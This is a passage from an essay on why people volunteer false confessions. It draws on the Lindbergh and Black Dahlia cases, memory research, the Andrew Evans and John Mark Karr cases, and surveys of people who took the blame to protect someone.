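The best reply is to limit the claim to guilt about a known earlier act. Suppose a man confesses to a fatal hit-and-run that happened while he was at work, and police then confirm that ten years earlier he had knocked down a cyclist and driven away. They can check whether he had told anyone about the earlier accident, or seemed troubled by it, before the later death was in the news. They can also check whether he drops the false confession once someone takes his confession to the earlier accident seriously. Remorseful words alone would prove little, since people can fake them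 and language models can generate them.

Such checks would still miss guilt about acts that left no trace and delusional guilt, where there may be no earlier act to find. For delusional guilt, though, a psychiatrist can look for other signs of severe depression and see whether the belief fades with treatment. Kassin and colleagues still list a "conscious or unconscious need for self-punishment" among the reasons people volunteer, but give no example. Without documented cases, displaced guilt is only a plausible motive for some volunteers, and nobody knows how many.

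## Crowds of confessors: the Lindbergh and Black Dahlia cases, 1932 to 1947

Two American crimes made voluntary false confession famous because so many people falsely confessed to them. On 1 March 1932, someone abducted Charles Lindbergh's infant son from the family's home in New Jersey and killed him. In January 1947, someone murdered 22-year-old Elizabeth Short, whom newspapers called the Black Dahlia, and left her body, cut in half, in a vacant lot in Los Angeles. The Lindbergh investigation led to Bruno Hauptmann, who had a significant amount of the ransom money and died in the electric chair in 1936, according to EBSCO's *Lindbergh baby kidnapping* (2022). Police never solved Short's murder.

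### How many people confessed

The usual figure of about 200 confessors in the Lindbergh case appeared in several articles in August 2006, when reporters looked for precedents for John Mark Karr's confession to the murder of JonBenét Ramsey. Shultz (2006), in *Confess now, 'nay' later?*, put the number at about 200, Time's *Telling Untruths* put it at more than 200, and Siemaszko (2006), in *Big case a big lure to 'confess'*, wrote "hundreds". None of them attributed the number to a police file, a 1930s newspaper or an official who had counted the confessors.

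The figure is probably older than 2006, since these writers are unlikely to have arrived at it independently. But their articles do not lead back to any count made during the investigation, and there may never have been one. It is also unclear who counted as a confessor. The total could include people who wrote anonymous letters, telephoned while drunk or walked into a police station, and including letters could make it many times larger. A large number is believable because the kidnapping drew what the website CrimeReads calls legions of journalists from newspapers, radio and newsreels, but the exact figure of 200 deserves little trust.

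The counts for the Black Dahlia case vary much more, from 25 to about 500, but several are dated. Deranged L.A. Crimes' *Black Dahlia*, a history of the false confessors, gives the earliest count. The Miami Herald published another in January 1960, in an article that Click Americana's *The Black Dahlia murder* reprints. Latson (2015), in *Black Dahlia Murder Case Hits 68 Years Unsolved*, describes the number as growing from dozens to hundreds.

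| Period | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to November 1950 | 25 | People who confessed | Deranged L.A. Crimes |
| Up to January 1960 | 39 | People who falsely confessed | Click Americana |
| Up to January 1960 | About 300 | Suspects | Click Americana |
| Original investigation | 60 | Confessions, mostly by men | Later accounts |
| Up to 2006 | About 500 | People who confessed | Time |
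| Up to 2015 | "Hundreds" | People who claimed responsibility | Latson |

The figures of 25 and 39 are the most useful, because they are closest to the events and consistent with each other. The figure of 60 fits them better if it counts confessions rather than people, since there cannot have been 60 confessors in the original investigation and only 39 by 1960. According to the Miami Herald, one man confessed four times, another three times and two others twice each, so the 39 people made at least 46 confessions. Letters may account for the rest of the 60. A farmer in Montana and men in Detroit, St. Louis and Chicago claimed the murder from a distance, and it is unclear whether the newspaper counted them.

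Most of the 300 suspects, who included an actor, an unemployed butcher and a used car salesman, cannot have confessed, because only 39 people had. Counting all the suspects as confessors would make the number of confessors almost eight times too high.

The figure of 500 is harder to believe. If 39 people had confessed by January 1960, about 460 more must have done so in the following 46 years. That is ten a year, compared with three a year in the first thirteen years. The total is not impossible, because books and films revived interest in the crime, and some of the later confessors reportedly had not been born in 1947. But a careless count could easily include the many later callers who accuse someone else. The Delacorte Review's *The Black Dahlia* (2020) cites a Los Angeles detective who said that people with repressed memories often called to say that the killer was their father, uncle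 or neighbour.

Even a detailed list of confessors can include people who didn't confess. Deranged L.A. Crimes lists two men who never claimed to have killed Short. Marvin Hart drunkenly told a taxi driver that he had just killed a man, and vice officers overheard Hugh Torbert saying that he had known Short.

The first weeks are the worst documented. According to a history of the investigation on CrimeReads, one Los Angeles Herald-Express story from that period mentioned "three confusing 'confessions'", but none of these accounts gives a full count from early 1947. The best-supported figure is about 40 people confessing in the first thirteen years. Larger figures are estimates or include people who did something other than confess.

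### Four of the confessors

In late January 1947, Minnie Sepulveda telephoned a Los Angeles police station from a bar. "I just stabbed a girl," she said. "I killed Elizabeth Short." Detectives quickly dismissed the claim. Deranged L.A. Crimes does not give their reasons, but Short had been dead for at least several days, so Sepulveda could not have "just" stabbed her. The Los Angeles Public Library has a press photograph of Sepulveda, *Confesses to Black Dahlia murder* (1947), but the photograph does not prove that she called to have her picture taken. She may have been drunk or had some other, unrecorded reason.

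Sepulveda's call may have been prompted by newspaper reports on 21 January that the police were now looking for a woman. She was one of two women who confessed in late January. The other, Emily Williams, had served in the Women's Army Corps and had a mental illness that the reports did not specify.

Daniel Voorhees, a 33-year-old porter from Phoenix, called the homicide squad on Tuesday 28 January and offered to surrender at a downtown street corner. He too may have been following the news. The press had just published a postcard from a "Black Dahlia Avenger" who promised to turn himself in on Wednesday morning. Detectives soon decided the postcard was a hoax. Voorhees said he couldn't stand it any longer and signed a one-line confession in which he misspelled Short's name. He also claimed he had dated her in 1941, when she was a 16-year-old schoolgirl and had not yet moved to California.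 The police psychiatrist postponed a lie detector test because Voorhees was so bewildered, and the police released him.

Voorhees's own words point to guilt, the psychiatrist saw confusion, and officials at the time also thought he wanted fame. He could have had all three motives. No one seems to have found out whether he felt guilty about something else, the obvious question for a follower of Reik.

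The most convincing confessor was Joseph Dumais, a 29-year-old Army corporal and combat veteran at Fort Dix, New Jersey. On 8 February the Herald-Express reported that Army authorities considered him "definitely" the murderer. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Celebrating 200 years* retells the Associated Press report, in which Dumais said he had known Short since 1942, had met her in a San Francisco café on 10 January, and had blacked out while drinking with her. The next thing he remembered was Pennsylvania Station in New York. His trousers had bloodstains that were "possibly" of Short's blood type, and his pockets were full of newspaper clippings about her murder.

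Almost a dozen soldiers discredited the confession by testifying that they had seen him at Fort Dix between 10 and 15 January. The Army sent him to a psychiatrist.

Dumais came forward himself, but his confession was only partly voluntary. His statement was 50 pages of questions and answers, which gave his questioners plenty of opportunity to shape it. They asked whether it seemed to him that he had committed the crime, and he said yes. This is a strange question to ask a man who has already confessed, and it suggests they knew he was inferring his guilt without remembering the act.

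His motive is unknown. The clippings show that he was absorbed in the case, which fits a wish for attention. He also said that he got rough with women when drunk and forgot about it afterwards, so he may have sincerely wondered whether he had done it. He may also have hoped to escape the embezzlement charge for which he was already under arrest, though confessing to murder seems a poor way to do that. Rob Warden, who later directed a centre on wrongful convictions, told Shultz about a similar case in which a Kentucky man facing a burglary charge in Missouri suddenly confessed to murdering a couple in Kentucky. Warden believed that the man was trying to get himself sent home.

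Max Handler, a 35-year-old bit-part film actor, confessed on 8 November 1950. He telephoned the police, said he was "cracking up", and signed a statement that he had killed the Black Dahlia and was sorry, although he did not remember doing it. Detectives had reason to take him seriously because Short's purse had contained a business card from the real estate company where he worked, and witnesses had seen a man who looked like him with a woman who looked like her at about the time of the murder. He was too distraught for a lie detector test.

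After several days in custody, Handler withdrew the confession. He said that "a lot of little men with violins" had been chasing him. He wanted police protection but knew the officers would laugh if he told them about the violins, so he confessed instead. The detectives referred him for a sanity test.

Handler feared an imaginary threat, but his reasoning was practical. Like the slave in Ulpian's case, he wanted a safe place. If he hadn't explained himself, almost anyone would have assumed that a minor actor who confessed to Hollywood's most famous murder wanted publicity.

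These four people are not representative, since writers remember the colourful confessors. The Miami Herald's article comes closer to a survey. The confessors it lists include a carnival worker, a Sunday school teacher, a mother of three and a homeless man who knew that his story would earn him a meal and a place to sleep. One-third of the 39 went to jail for other crimes or to mental institutions. The newspaper called some of them "crackpot publicity seekers", while psychiatrists attributed other confessions to exhibitionism or "mental suicide". The idea of mental suicide resembles Lord Clarendon's view of Robert Hubert, and the homeless man had the motive that *Vanity or Madness?* described in 1888.

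### The case for attention

A wish to be noticed remains a good explanation for at least some of these confessions, because the newspapers offered so much attention. The Los Angeles Examiner kept the murder on its front page for 35 days. According to CrimeReads, Captain Jack Donahoe, the head of the homicide detail, met reporters every day and commented even on dubious tips, partly to show that the police were busy. City editors had space to fill and little real news, so they printed crank letters and confessions they probably knew were worthless. The two lead detectives refused to take part in the publicity.

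The coverage also gave the confessors material for their stories. To claim a murder, a person needs to know the victim's name, where she spent her time and roughly what happened to her. In 1947 the newspapers printed all of this. They also reported what kind of killer the police suspected at the time, which may have encouraged Sepulveda and Voorhees.

Confessors got attention immediately. Voorhees needed only one phone call to interest a detective lieutenant and a police psychiatrist, and Dumais's photograph appeared at the top of front pages across the country. Most confessors were soon free again, although prosecutors charged several with obstruction of justice. A lonely or obscure person might think a few days of being important were worth a night in a cell.

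Kassin, an expert on false confessions, told Siemaszko that some people have "a pathological need for attention, fame or recognition". The criminologist Jim Fisher told Time that some false confessors want a chance to be in the history books, though he also mentioned mental illness and extreme guilt about another crime.

The timing of the confessions also gives some support to the idea that people confess to get attention, since they should then confess when a case is getting attention. Fewer people confessed as the murder left the headlines, and Click Americana reports that new books and articles about it still bring in tips and confessions.

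But the same pattern would appear even if nobody wanted attention. A person has to hear about a crime before confessing to it, whatever the reason. Someone with delusions is more likely to include a murder in them if it is in every newspaper, and a homeless man who wants a bed will choose a crime that the desk sergeant recognises. Heavy coverage would therefore increase confessions from every motive, so their timing shows that publicity matters but not why.

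The label "fame-seeker" is also weaker evidence of motive than it seems, because it often comes from a reporter who never met the confessor. Latson writes that fame-seekers all over the city wanted to play a part, and Siemaszko writes that the Lindbergh confessors were nobodies trying to become somebodies. Both wrote more than sixty years after the events and did not name the people they described. None of the four Black Dahlia confessors described above is recorded as saying they wanted to be famous, though few people would admit that.

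Some confessions were anonymous and could not have made the confessor famous. On 14 March 1947 a beach caretaker in Venice, California, noticed a pile of men's clothes by the water. A pencilled note in one of the shoes said that the writer had killed the Black Dahlia and was too much of a coward to turn himself in. The note was unsigned, and the clothes gave no clue to their owner. It may have been a hoax by someone who enjoyed seeing it in the papers.

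A confessor can also be ill and want attention, as officials believed was true of Voorhees. Better evidence that a confessor wanted attention would be something he did before anyone asked about his motives, such as calling a newspaper before the police, asking for a photographer or keeping cuttings about himself. Dumais's clippings are close to this kind of evidence, but they were about Short rather than about him.

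### Held-back details

In *Confessions and the Station House Syndrome*, the law professor Henry Foster (1969) described an "epidemic of false confessions" after publicised crimes as something police and prosecutors already knew about, but he gave no count either. Police facing such an epidemic need a quick way to tell whether anyone who confessed is guilty, rather than an explanation of each person's motive, because a false confession can do harm before anyone disproves it. In 1991 a man called from a mental hospital to confess to killing six Buddhist monks near Phoenix, and he named three accomplices. According to Shultz, all three then signed false confessions of their own.

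The standard test of a confession is whether the person knows a held-back detail, a fact about the crime that police have deliberately kept from the public. The real offender should know it, while someone who has only read the newspapers would have to guess.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how useful such a detail is. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the culprit is among the people who confess, and that 60 innocent people also confess. The odds that any particular confessor is guilty are then 0.2 to 60, or 1 to 300. Suppose also that a culprit would know the held-back detail 90 percent of the time and an outsider would guess it 1 percent of the time.

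The culprit is then 90 times as likely as an outsider to answer correctly (0.90 divided by 0.01), so a correct answer multiplies the 1-to-300 odds of guilt by 90. The new odds are 90 to 300, a probability of about 23 percent. If the confessor also knows another detail equally hard to guess, the odds are multiplied by 90 again, to 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. The table shows the same calculation as expected numbers of people.

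| Confessors who remain (invented numbers) | Guilty | Innocent | Chance that one of them is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who confesses | 0.2 | 60 | 0.3% |
| Those who know one detail | 0.18 | 0.6 | 23% |
| Those who know two details | 0.162 | 0.006 | 96% |

One correct detail is not enough to identify the culprit because so many people confess. With 60 innocent confessors guessing, the police should expect 0.6 lucky guesses, more than the 0.18 correct answers they can expect from the culprit. With 200 innocent confessors, the figure usually given for the Lindbergh case, one correct detail would raise a confessor's probability of guilt to only about 8 percent, and two would raise it to about 89 percent. A wrong answer lowers the original odds of guilt from 1:300 to about 1:3,000, but not to zero, since real offenders forget things.

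The calculation for two details works only if they are independent. If both concern the same wound, anyone who has heard about one has probably heard about the other, so the second answer adds little.

Once the press has printed a detail, innocent readers are as likely to know it as the culprit, so a correct answer leaves the odds of guilt at 1 to 300. A partial leak is almost as damaging. If a third of the innocent confessors have heard the detail, a correct answer raises the probability of guilt to slightly less than 1 percent. Hubert's ability to find the bakery was worthless as evidence for the same reason.

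Police had few details left to withhold in Short's case. The Los Angeles Daily News of 15 January 1947, transcribed in *The 'Black Dahlia' case*, reported on the day the body was found that the killer had cut it cleanly at the waist, and gave the distance between the legs and the sidewalk. Police concealed the real cause of death, bleeding from blows to the head and cuts to the face, by letting false reports circulate that the killer had tortured Short for hours. A false report can help test a confession, because a confessor who describes the torture has probably learned about the crime from the newspapers.

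Held-back details do not seem to have decided any of the four cases, though. Police relied on an alibi in Dumais's case and, in Voorhees's, on what they knew of Short's life, since he claimed to have dated her. Handler withdrew his confession. Dumais and Handler also said they could not remember the killing. A confessor who claims a blackout has an excuse for getting every detail wrong, so testing him on held-back details hardly works, and police have to find out where he was at the time.

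The test also fails if the questioners give the detail away. An officer may mention the weapon in a question, show the suspect a photograph or react visibly when he guesses correctly, and the next version of the confession will be more accurate. That may be how Bottoms and Jeffers, the two volunteers whom police interrogated, confessed so accurately. Garrett begins *The Substance of False Confessions* with the question of how an innocent person could confess convincingly. When he wrote it, DNA tests had exonerated more than 250 American convicts, and over forty of them had falsely confessed to rapes and murders. Kassin told Shultz that when a confessor gets the key details right, the next question is where he got them. Police can answer it only if they recorded the questioning from the beginning and kept a list of what they had told the press.

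## Confusing fantasy with fact: clinical research, 1981 to 2006

Joseph Dumais and Max Handler, two of the Black Dahlia confessors, said they had no memory of the killing. Other false confessors describe the crime as if they remember it, and some may be sincere. In 1981 the American psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published a theory of how people distinguish memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Their theory was not about confessions, but it suggests how an innocent person could come to remember committing a crime.

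### How people sort their memories

Johnson and Raye used the term "reality monitoring" for the process of telling memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Everyone occasionally fails at it, for instance by remembering keys on a table without knowing whether they saw them there or only imagined them. *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns* (Finke, Johnson and Shyi, 1988) explains that a memory does not usually carry a label showing where it came from. People work out its source later from its features, which differ on average between real and imagined events.

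| Feature of the memory | Real event | Imagined event |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory detail, such as colours and sounds | More | Less |
| Place and time | More | Less |
| Detail about what happened and who was involved | More | Less |
| Traces of the mental effort of producing it | Less | More |

Someone who saw a film last week can usually remember the cinema and several scenes, while someone who only thought about going has few such details but may remember thinking about it. An imagined event can therefore be mistaken for a real one if it is unusually vivid or came to mind without effort.

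Several experiments support the idea that vividness misleads people. In *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences*, blindfolded volunteers tasted four fruits and imagined tasting four others. A week later, those who had concentrated on many sensory qualities tended to remember the imagined fruits as real, while those who had concentrated on only a few could tell the difference. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* proposes a simpler rule for judgements made at the moment of seeing, which is that people treat an image as real if it is strong enough to pass a threshold, whatever produced it.

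A 1984 study by Johnson, Raye and a colleague found that people had more trouble with memories of their real dreams than with memories of dreams they had deliberately made up. This is presumably because dreaming takes no effort, so people have no memory of composing the dream.

Finke and colleagues tested the role of effort more directly by showing 96 students a mixture of whole and half shapes. Some students had to complete the halves in their imagination. These students were later worse than the others at remembering which shapes they had seen whole when the missing half was a left-right mirror image, which is easier to imagine. When the same shapes were turned on their side, completing them took more effort, and these students made no more mistakes than the others.

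Repetition also matters. In *Dissociativity, Imagery Vividness, and Reality Monitoring*, Koppenhaver, Kumar and Pekala showed 220 students pictures of 18 common objects, such as a banana or a car. Each picture appeared two, five or eight times, and between showings the students imagined it two, five or eight times. They then estimated how often they had seen each picture.

| Times imagined | Times actually seen (average) | Students' estimate (average) |
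|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4.89 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.33 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.83 |

Imagining a picture six more times raised the students' estimate of how often they had seen it by about one. Six more real showings raised the estimate by about three, so the students were still much more sensitive to what they had seen than to what they had imagined. The researchers had expected people prone to dissociation, the splitting of the mind that Münsterberg blamed for the Chicago confession, to be misled more easily, but found that they were not.

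None of these experiments used crime reports, but it is reasonable to infer that they are relevant, because heavy news coverage of a murder supplies both detail and repetition. A newspaper reader has seen the victim's face and may picture the rest of the scene every time the story appears. Finke and colleagues argue that people are especially likely to mistake such a mixture of seen and imagined details for something they saw. Similarly, a person who has heard that a spy threw a secret document into a fireplace may later claim to have heard that the spy burned it.

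Imagining an event can also make people more confident that it happened in their own past, an effect psychologists call "imagination inflation." *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* describes a woman who, after months in therapy, remembered satanic rituals that had never taken place.

Mental illness can weaken one of the cues. In *Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations*, Bentall, Baker and Havers (1991) tested 22 patients who were hearing voices, 16 patients who had delusions but had never hallucinated, and 22 healthy people, mostly nursing staff. Participants answered clues that the experimenter read out, some easy (a dwelling beginning with H) and some hard (a fruit beginning with T). They also repeated words that the experimenter supplied. A week later, they heard all these words again, mixed with new ones, and had to say where each had come from. The table shows how often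 they attributed their own answers to the experimenter.

| Group | Hard clues | Easy clues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients hearing voices | 26% | 31% |
| Patients with delusions only | 10% | 26% |
| Healthy people | 8% | 26% |

People in the other two groups rarely made this mistake with hard answers, probably because they remembered the effort of finding them. The patients who heard voices made it about three times as often, and the effort of finding an answer hardly helped them avoid it.

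The result for the patients with delusions is relevant because people often describe sincere false confessors as deluded. These patients were less accurate than the healthy group overall, but they rarely credited someone else with an answer they had worked hard to find. The group was small and the task involved words rather than crimes, but the result suggests that a man with a delusion that he is a murderer may be convinced of it without having a false memory of a murder, just as another patient may be convinced that his neighbours are spying on him.

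All these laboratory errors, such as miscounting pictures of a banana, are much smaller than falsely remembering a murder. Most people who imagine a murder also know that they were somewhere else. The mistake is more likely to persist in someone who has no clear memory of what he was doing at the time.

### Andrew Evans

Andrew Evans was a 17-year-old soldier at Whittington Barracks in Staffordshire, England, when someone battered 14-year-old Judith Roberts to death nearby on 7 June 1972. According to Inner Temple Library's *Miscarriages of Justice* (2017), Evans was socially awkward and semi-literate, and had joined the army to prove himself. The army was discharging him because of an asthma attack, and he left the barracks the day after the murder. In September his doctor prescribed Valium for depression.

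Police asked every soldier who had been living at the barracks to fill in a form about his whereabouts on 7 June. Evans wrote that he had been there all day and named three soldiers who could confirm it. Police found that two of them had left before that date, and could not trace the third. On 8 October officers visited Evans at his grandmother's house to ask about the form. He became extremely agitated, and after they left he told his grandmother he was afraid he had committed the murder. The next day he went to the police and asked to see a photograph of Judith Roberts.

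| Stage | What came from Evans | What came from other people |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October, at home | Fear that he was the murderer | Questions about his account of 7 June |
| 9 October, at the police station | Dreams about the girl and a request for her photograph; then "I don't know whether I've done it or not" and "I must have killed her" | A question about whether he thought he had done it |
| Up to the charge on 12 October | Growing insistence that he was guilty; some correct details and many wrong ones | Repeated questioning, often without the legal warning, and no offer of a solicitor |
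| Shortly before and during the trial | Denial that he had done it | A diagnosis of amnesia, and questioning under barbiturates to overcome it |

Evans began to suspect himself after a police visit. He went to the station and volunteered this suspicion, which became a confession only when officers began to question him. His case is therefore partly voluntary and partly police-induced.

"I must have killed her" is also an odd thing for a murderer to say, because people who remember doing something do not usually say that they must have done it. Kassin and colleagues quote a similar statement from Peter Reilly, an American teenager whom police questioned for hours in 1973 about his mother's death: "Well, it really looks like I did it." Reilly later developed a vivid false memory of cutting her throat.

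The theory of reality monitoring explains part of what happened to Evans. Dreaming leaves few traces of mental effort in memory, so he could later mistake a face from a dream for one he had seen while awake. *Unreliable admissions to homicide* (1999), written by three expert witnesses from his appeal, concluded that he had experienced a form of source amnesia, which means remembering something without knowing where the memory came from.

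They also connected the case with memory distrust syndrome, a term Gudjonsson and his colleague James MacKeith introduced in 1982. People with this condition trust their memory so little that they rely on what others suggest. Evans had just faced questions about an account of 7 June that was partly wrong. Forgetting which soldiers were still at the barracks is an ordinary mistake, but an anxious and depressed teenager might take it as a sign that he could have forgotten something much worse.

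The people who treated him seem to have reasoned in the same way. They took his inability to remember the murder as amnesia, when the simpler explanation was that he had not been there. They then used abreaction, in which a patient answers questions under a sedative that is supposed to release buried memories. The expert witnesses concluded that the repeated sessions confused both Evans and the court. The drugs probably did not cause the confession, though, since the sessions seem to have taken place after police had charged him, and he began to say he was innocent during them.

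Evans had withdrawn the confession before his trial in 1973, but he could not prove where he had been. The court convicted him and sentenced him to life imprisonment. He did not try to prove his innocence until 1994, when he told his story to a Greenpeace member who had come to give a talk in the prison.

The main issue in the appeal was how Evans had known correct details that an outsider would have been unlikely to know. His barrister, Patrick O'Connor, argued that he could have picked them up from television or from police officers, and that the original trial had not examined this closely. After 25 years it was too late to find out. On 3 December 1997 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. The judges found the confession unreliable and criticised the police for questioning Evans without proper cautions, a doctor or a solicitor. Inner Temple Library reports that the prosecution had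 no scientific or identification evidence linking him to the crime.

The court did not have to decide who killed Judith Roberts, and nobody has identified the killer since. Evans's confession therefore does not meet Drizin and Leo's strict standard for a proven false confession, although almost nothing apart from his own words ever connected him with the murder.

In 2000 Evans said he had confessed because he thought it would rid him of everything going on in his head. That sounds more like the relief Reik described than a simple mistake of memory.

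### A list that explains but does not predict

When Kassin and Wrightsman set out their three types of false confession in 1985, they also suggested the four familiar motives for volunteering one. Later work added others. In 1992, Michael Radelet and his colleagues described a man who wanted to impress his girlfriend, and in 2003 Gudjonsson described a man who wanted revenge on the police.

Confusing fantasy with fact differs from the other items on the list because it is a false belief, not a motive. Many real murderers remember their crimes and never turn themselves in, so a man who wrongly believes he is a murderer also needs a reason to confess, such as guilt, fear or a wish for relief. This item should therefore nearly always appear together with another one.

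More seriously, the list does not predict who will confess. Wanting attention and feeling guilty, like the guilt Freud attributed to nearly everyone, are far too common to explain why a few people confess. Researchers can also add a new reason whenever they find a case that does not fit, so no case can prove the list wrong. Kassin and colleagues come close to conceding the point when they call the reasons for voluntary confessions "idiosyncratic".

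Voluntary false confessions are too rare to predict from any list of motives. By 1960, 39 people had falsely confessed to killing Elizabeth Short, in a country with roughly 100 million adults. If one adult in a hundred had an intense need for attention, and all 39 confessors came from this group of a million, only about one in 26,000 of the group would have confessed. Even a perfect test for that need would therefore have been almost useless for identifying the confessors.

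Predicting false confessions is more realistic for people whom police interrogate than for volunteers, because far more suspects face the same pressure. Gudjonsson developed tests of how suggestible and compliant a suspect is, which have helped overturn wrongful convictions. But a volunteer confesses before police have put any pressure on him, so testing how well he would resist it does little to explain why he came forward.

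The list is more useful once somebody has confessed, because investigators can check for different things depending on the motive. If the motive was revenge, the confessor probably has a history with the police. If he wanted to impress someone, he may have told that person first. If he believes his story, an interviewer can ask whether he remembers the place, the sounds and what he did afterwards, or has only concluded that he must be guilty. Motives can also change during questioning, as they may have for the serial confessors Henry Lee Lucas and Sture Bergwall. Rewards from investigators mattered in both cases.

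### John Mark Karr

In August 2006 John Mark Karr, an American former schoolteacher living in Thailand, confessed to one of the best-known unsolved murders in the United States, that of JonBenét Ramsey. She was a six-year-old who had competed in child beauty pageants and was killed in her home in Boulder, Colorado, in December 1996. After his arrest Karr told reporters in Bangkok that he had been with her when she died and that her death was an accident. Shultz reported that week that Karr had also sent emails to a University of Colorado journalism professor who had produced documentaries about the case.

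Prosecutors dropped the case against him before the end of the month, after DNA evidence failed to place him at the scene, according to A&E Crime + Investigation's *The Different Types of False Confessions and How Often They Occur* (2025). Relatives also said that he had spent that Christmas with them, far from Colorado, and investigators found no evidence beyond his own statements that he had been in Boulder.

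Taken together, the evidence against Karr's confession left no good reason to believe it, although each piece had a weakness. The DNA from an unknown male on the girl's clothing was not Karr's, but this clears him only if it came from the killer. A prosecutor used the same kind of argument to dismiss a DNA result in Juan Rivera's case. Relatives can be mistaken or lie out of loyalty, so their word is weaker evidence than the jail records that cleared the men in Chicago. The detail in the confession did not make it more credible, because the press had been covering the murder for almost ten years.

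Karr's motive was harder to establish. On 18 August, before the DNA result, Siemaszko said he was not the first person to become "an instant celebrity by confessing to a spectacular homicide". Rob Warden told Shultz that mentally ill people walked into police stations every day to confess to famous murders. Kassin raised a need for attention, delusions, and guilt about something else as possible motives. His caution was sensible, since it was too early to know whether Karr was guilty.

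The known facts about Karr's confession fit more than one explanation. His emails about the murder suggest a private obsession, since writing emails is a poor way to become famous. But he was writing to a man who made documentaries about the murder, so he may have hoped for an audience. He also knew a great deal about the case. He might have pictured the murder for so many years that he began to remember it, much as the students remembered extra sightings of a banana, or he might have studied the case to fool the police. The confession also got him a flight back to the United States. Wharton's homesick sailors may have confessed to get home, but there is no good evidence that Karr did.

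A convincing manner on television would have been poor evidence that Karr's story was true, because a false memory can look and sound like a true one. In *Do False Memories Look Real?*, Shaw (2020) showed 124 people two videos of the same person, one describing a true memory and the other a false memory that researchers had implanted. Viewers correctly identified false memories of committing a crime 53 percent of the time, which was no better than chance. In a second study, people who heard only the sound identified 32 percent of the false memories. Shaw did not include deliberate liars, so her results do not show whether viewers could have told if Karr was sincere or lying.

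Observers may also have disagreed because they were looking for a single answer. A man can enjoy the attention that a confession brings and still half believe it, and he may start with a fantasy and become committed to it only when reporters arrive. It would have been more useful to ask separately whether Karr believed his story and what he hoped to gain by telling it. Evans suspected that he was guilty and wanted relief, which partly answers both questions in his case, but the public evidence is not enough to answer either one for Karr.

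This also makes motives hard to count. A researcher who has to assign Karr to one category must guess, and a table built from many such guesses will look more precise than it is. A survey can reduce the problem by asking confessors to select every reason that applies.

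## Protecting someone else: surveys and experiments, 2003 to 2026

When researchers ask people why they confessed to something they had not done, protecting someone else is one of the most common answers. Older writers paid this motive little attention. Ulpian and Wharton did not mention it, Münsterberg gave it one sentence, and reporters who wrote about the Lindbergh and Black Dahlia confessors focused mostly on fame as a motive.

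Kassin and colleagues summarise two American-led surveys. Malloy and colleagues (2014) asked young people in detention whether they had ever falsely confessed to the police. Seventeen percent said they had, and 51.5 percent of those, or about one in eleven of all the detainees, said they did it to protect someone. Redlich and colleagues (2010) questioned offenders with mental illness, and 53 percent of those who had falsely confessed said they wanted to protect the real offender.

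*Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent* reports a German survey that asked about all four familiar motives. Researchers interviewed 153 patients in six forensic hospitals, which hold offenders whom courts have sent for psychiatric or addiction treatment. Police had questioned 95 of the patients about at least one offence they said they had not committed, and 24 of the 95 had confessed to one. The interviewers read these 24 a list of possible reasons, and they could choose more than one.

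| Reason for confessing falsely | Patients (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Protecting the real offender | 15 |
| Pressure from the police interview | 6 |
| Police said the evidence was strong | 4 |
| Hope of a lighter sentence | 4 |
| Hope of release from custody | 3 |
| Feeling unwell, for example overtired | 2 |
| Pressure from the real offender | 2 |
| Wanting attention | 1 |
| Feeling guilty | 0 |
| Being convinced they had done it | 0 |
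| Something else | 5 |

Protecting someone was a far more common motive than the other three, which together accounted for one patient. No patient gave guilt as a reason for confessing falsely, although 35 of the 124 patients who had confessed truthfully to some offence said they had wanted to ease their conscience.

The sample is small, however. Even if 12 percent of all such false confessors acted from guilt, a sample of 24 would include none of them about one time in twenty. In the sample, 63 percent were protecting someone, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent.

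A survey like this will also miss sincere false confessors. A man who still believes he committed a murder will not tell an interviewer that his confession was false, so the survey will count it as true. The researchers also left out patients who might have been too ill to give informed consent.

Court records partly support the surveys. In the German retrials mentioned earlier, a third of the false confessions (22 of 66) were volunteered to protect the real offender. That is a smaller share than the surveys suggest, but such records miss many of the people who take the blame.

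### Were they volunteers?

Judging from the examples that patients in the German survey gave, police had often mistaken them for the culprit in an offence that someone they knew had committed. Most had not gone to the police to confess. A patient in this position could stay silent, confess, or deny the offence and perhaps draw attention to his friend. The researchers suspect that many would not have confessed if police had not interviewed them, and that some confessed falsely rather than betray a friend.

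This is blame-taking, but it is only partly voluntary in the psychologists' sense. Still, the 15 patients who were protecting someone gave almost no other reasons. Two said the real offender had pressured them, and one hoped for a lighter sentence. All the patients who complained of police pressure were among the other nine. The interview may have given the 15 an opportunity to take the blame without being, in their view, the reason they did so.

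The patients may not have understood their own motives accurately or reported them honestly. A person who gave in after three hours of questions might prefer to remember that he was shielding a friend, because loyalty is a more flattering explanation than weakness. Nobody checked whether the people the patients said they were protecting existed, or whether the patients were innocent.

### For whom people take the blame

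Schneider and colleagues varied the relationship between the driver and the participant, and kept everything else the same, in their story about a speeding driver. They gave it to 211 people, mostly students, and then to 232 older people from an online panel. The driver had been 36 km/h over the limit and already had several traffic offences, so they would lose their licence for this one. The participant had a clean record. If participants claimed to have been driving, the only lasting consequence would be an entry in the German register of traffic offenders, because the driver promised to refund the €120 fine. The speed camera's picture was poor, so the authorities would probably believe the lie.

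The researchers randomly assigned participants to imagine a close relative, a close friend or an acquaintance as the driver. They excluded anyone who described a romantic partner.

| Driver | First experiment: would take the blame | Second experiment: would take the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Close relative | 84.3% | 52.9% |
| Close friend | 63.5% | 31.7% |
| Acquaintance | 23.9% | 23.2% |
| All participants | 57.8% | 34.9% |

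Participants were more willing to take the blame for relatives than for friends in both experiments, although they did not feel noticeably closer to the relatives. In the second experiment, relatives averaged 46 and friends 45 on a closeness scale that ran up to 56. If willingness depended only on closeness, participants should have been about equally willing to take the blame for either group. Psychologists call the extra help that relatives receive a "kinship premium". One explanation is that evolution has favoured people who help those who share their genes, but these experiments could not test that.

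The difference between friends and acquaintances was large in the first experiment but small enough to be due to chance in the second. Schneider and colleagues had described the acquaintance as slightly less of a stranger the second time, which may have narrowed the gap. The participants were also older, averaging about 50 compared with 26 in the first experiment, and loyalty to friends may matter more to younger people. Age could also explain the lower overall rate, since older people are more likely to have a licence of their own to worry about.

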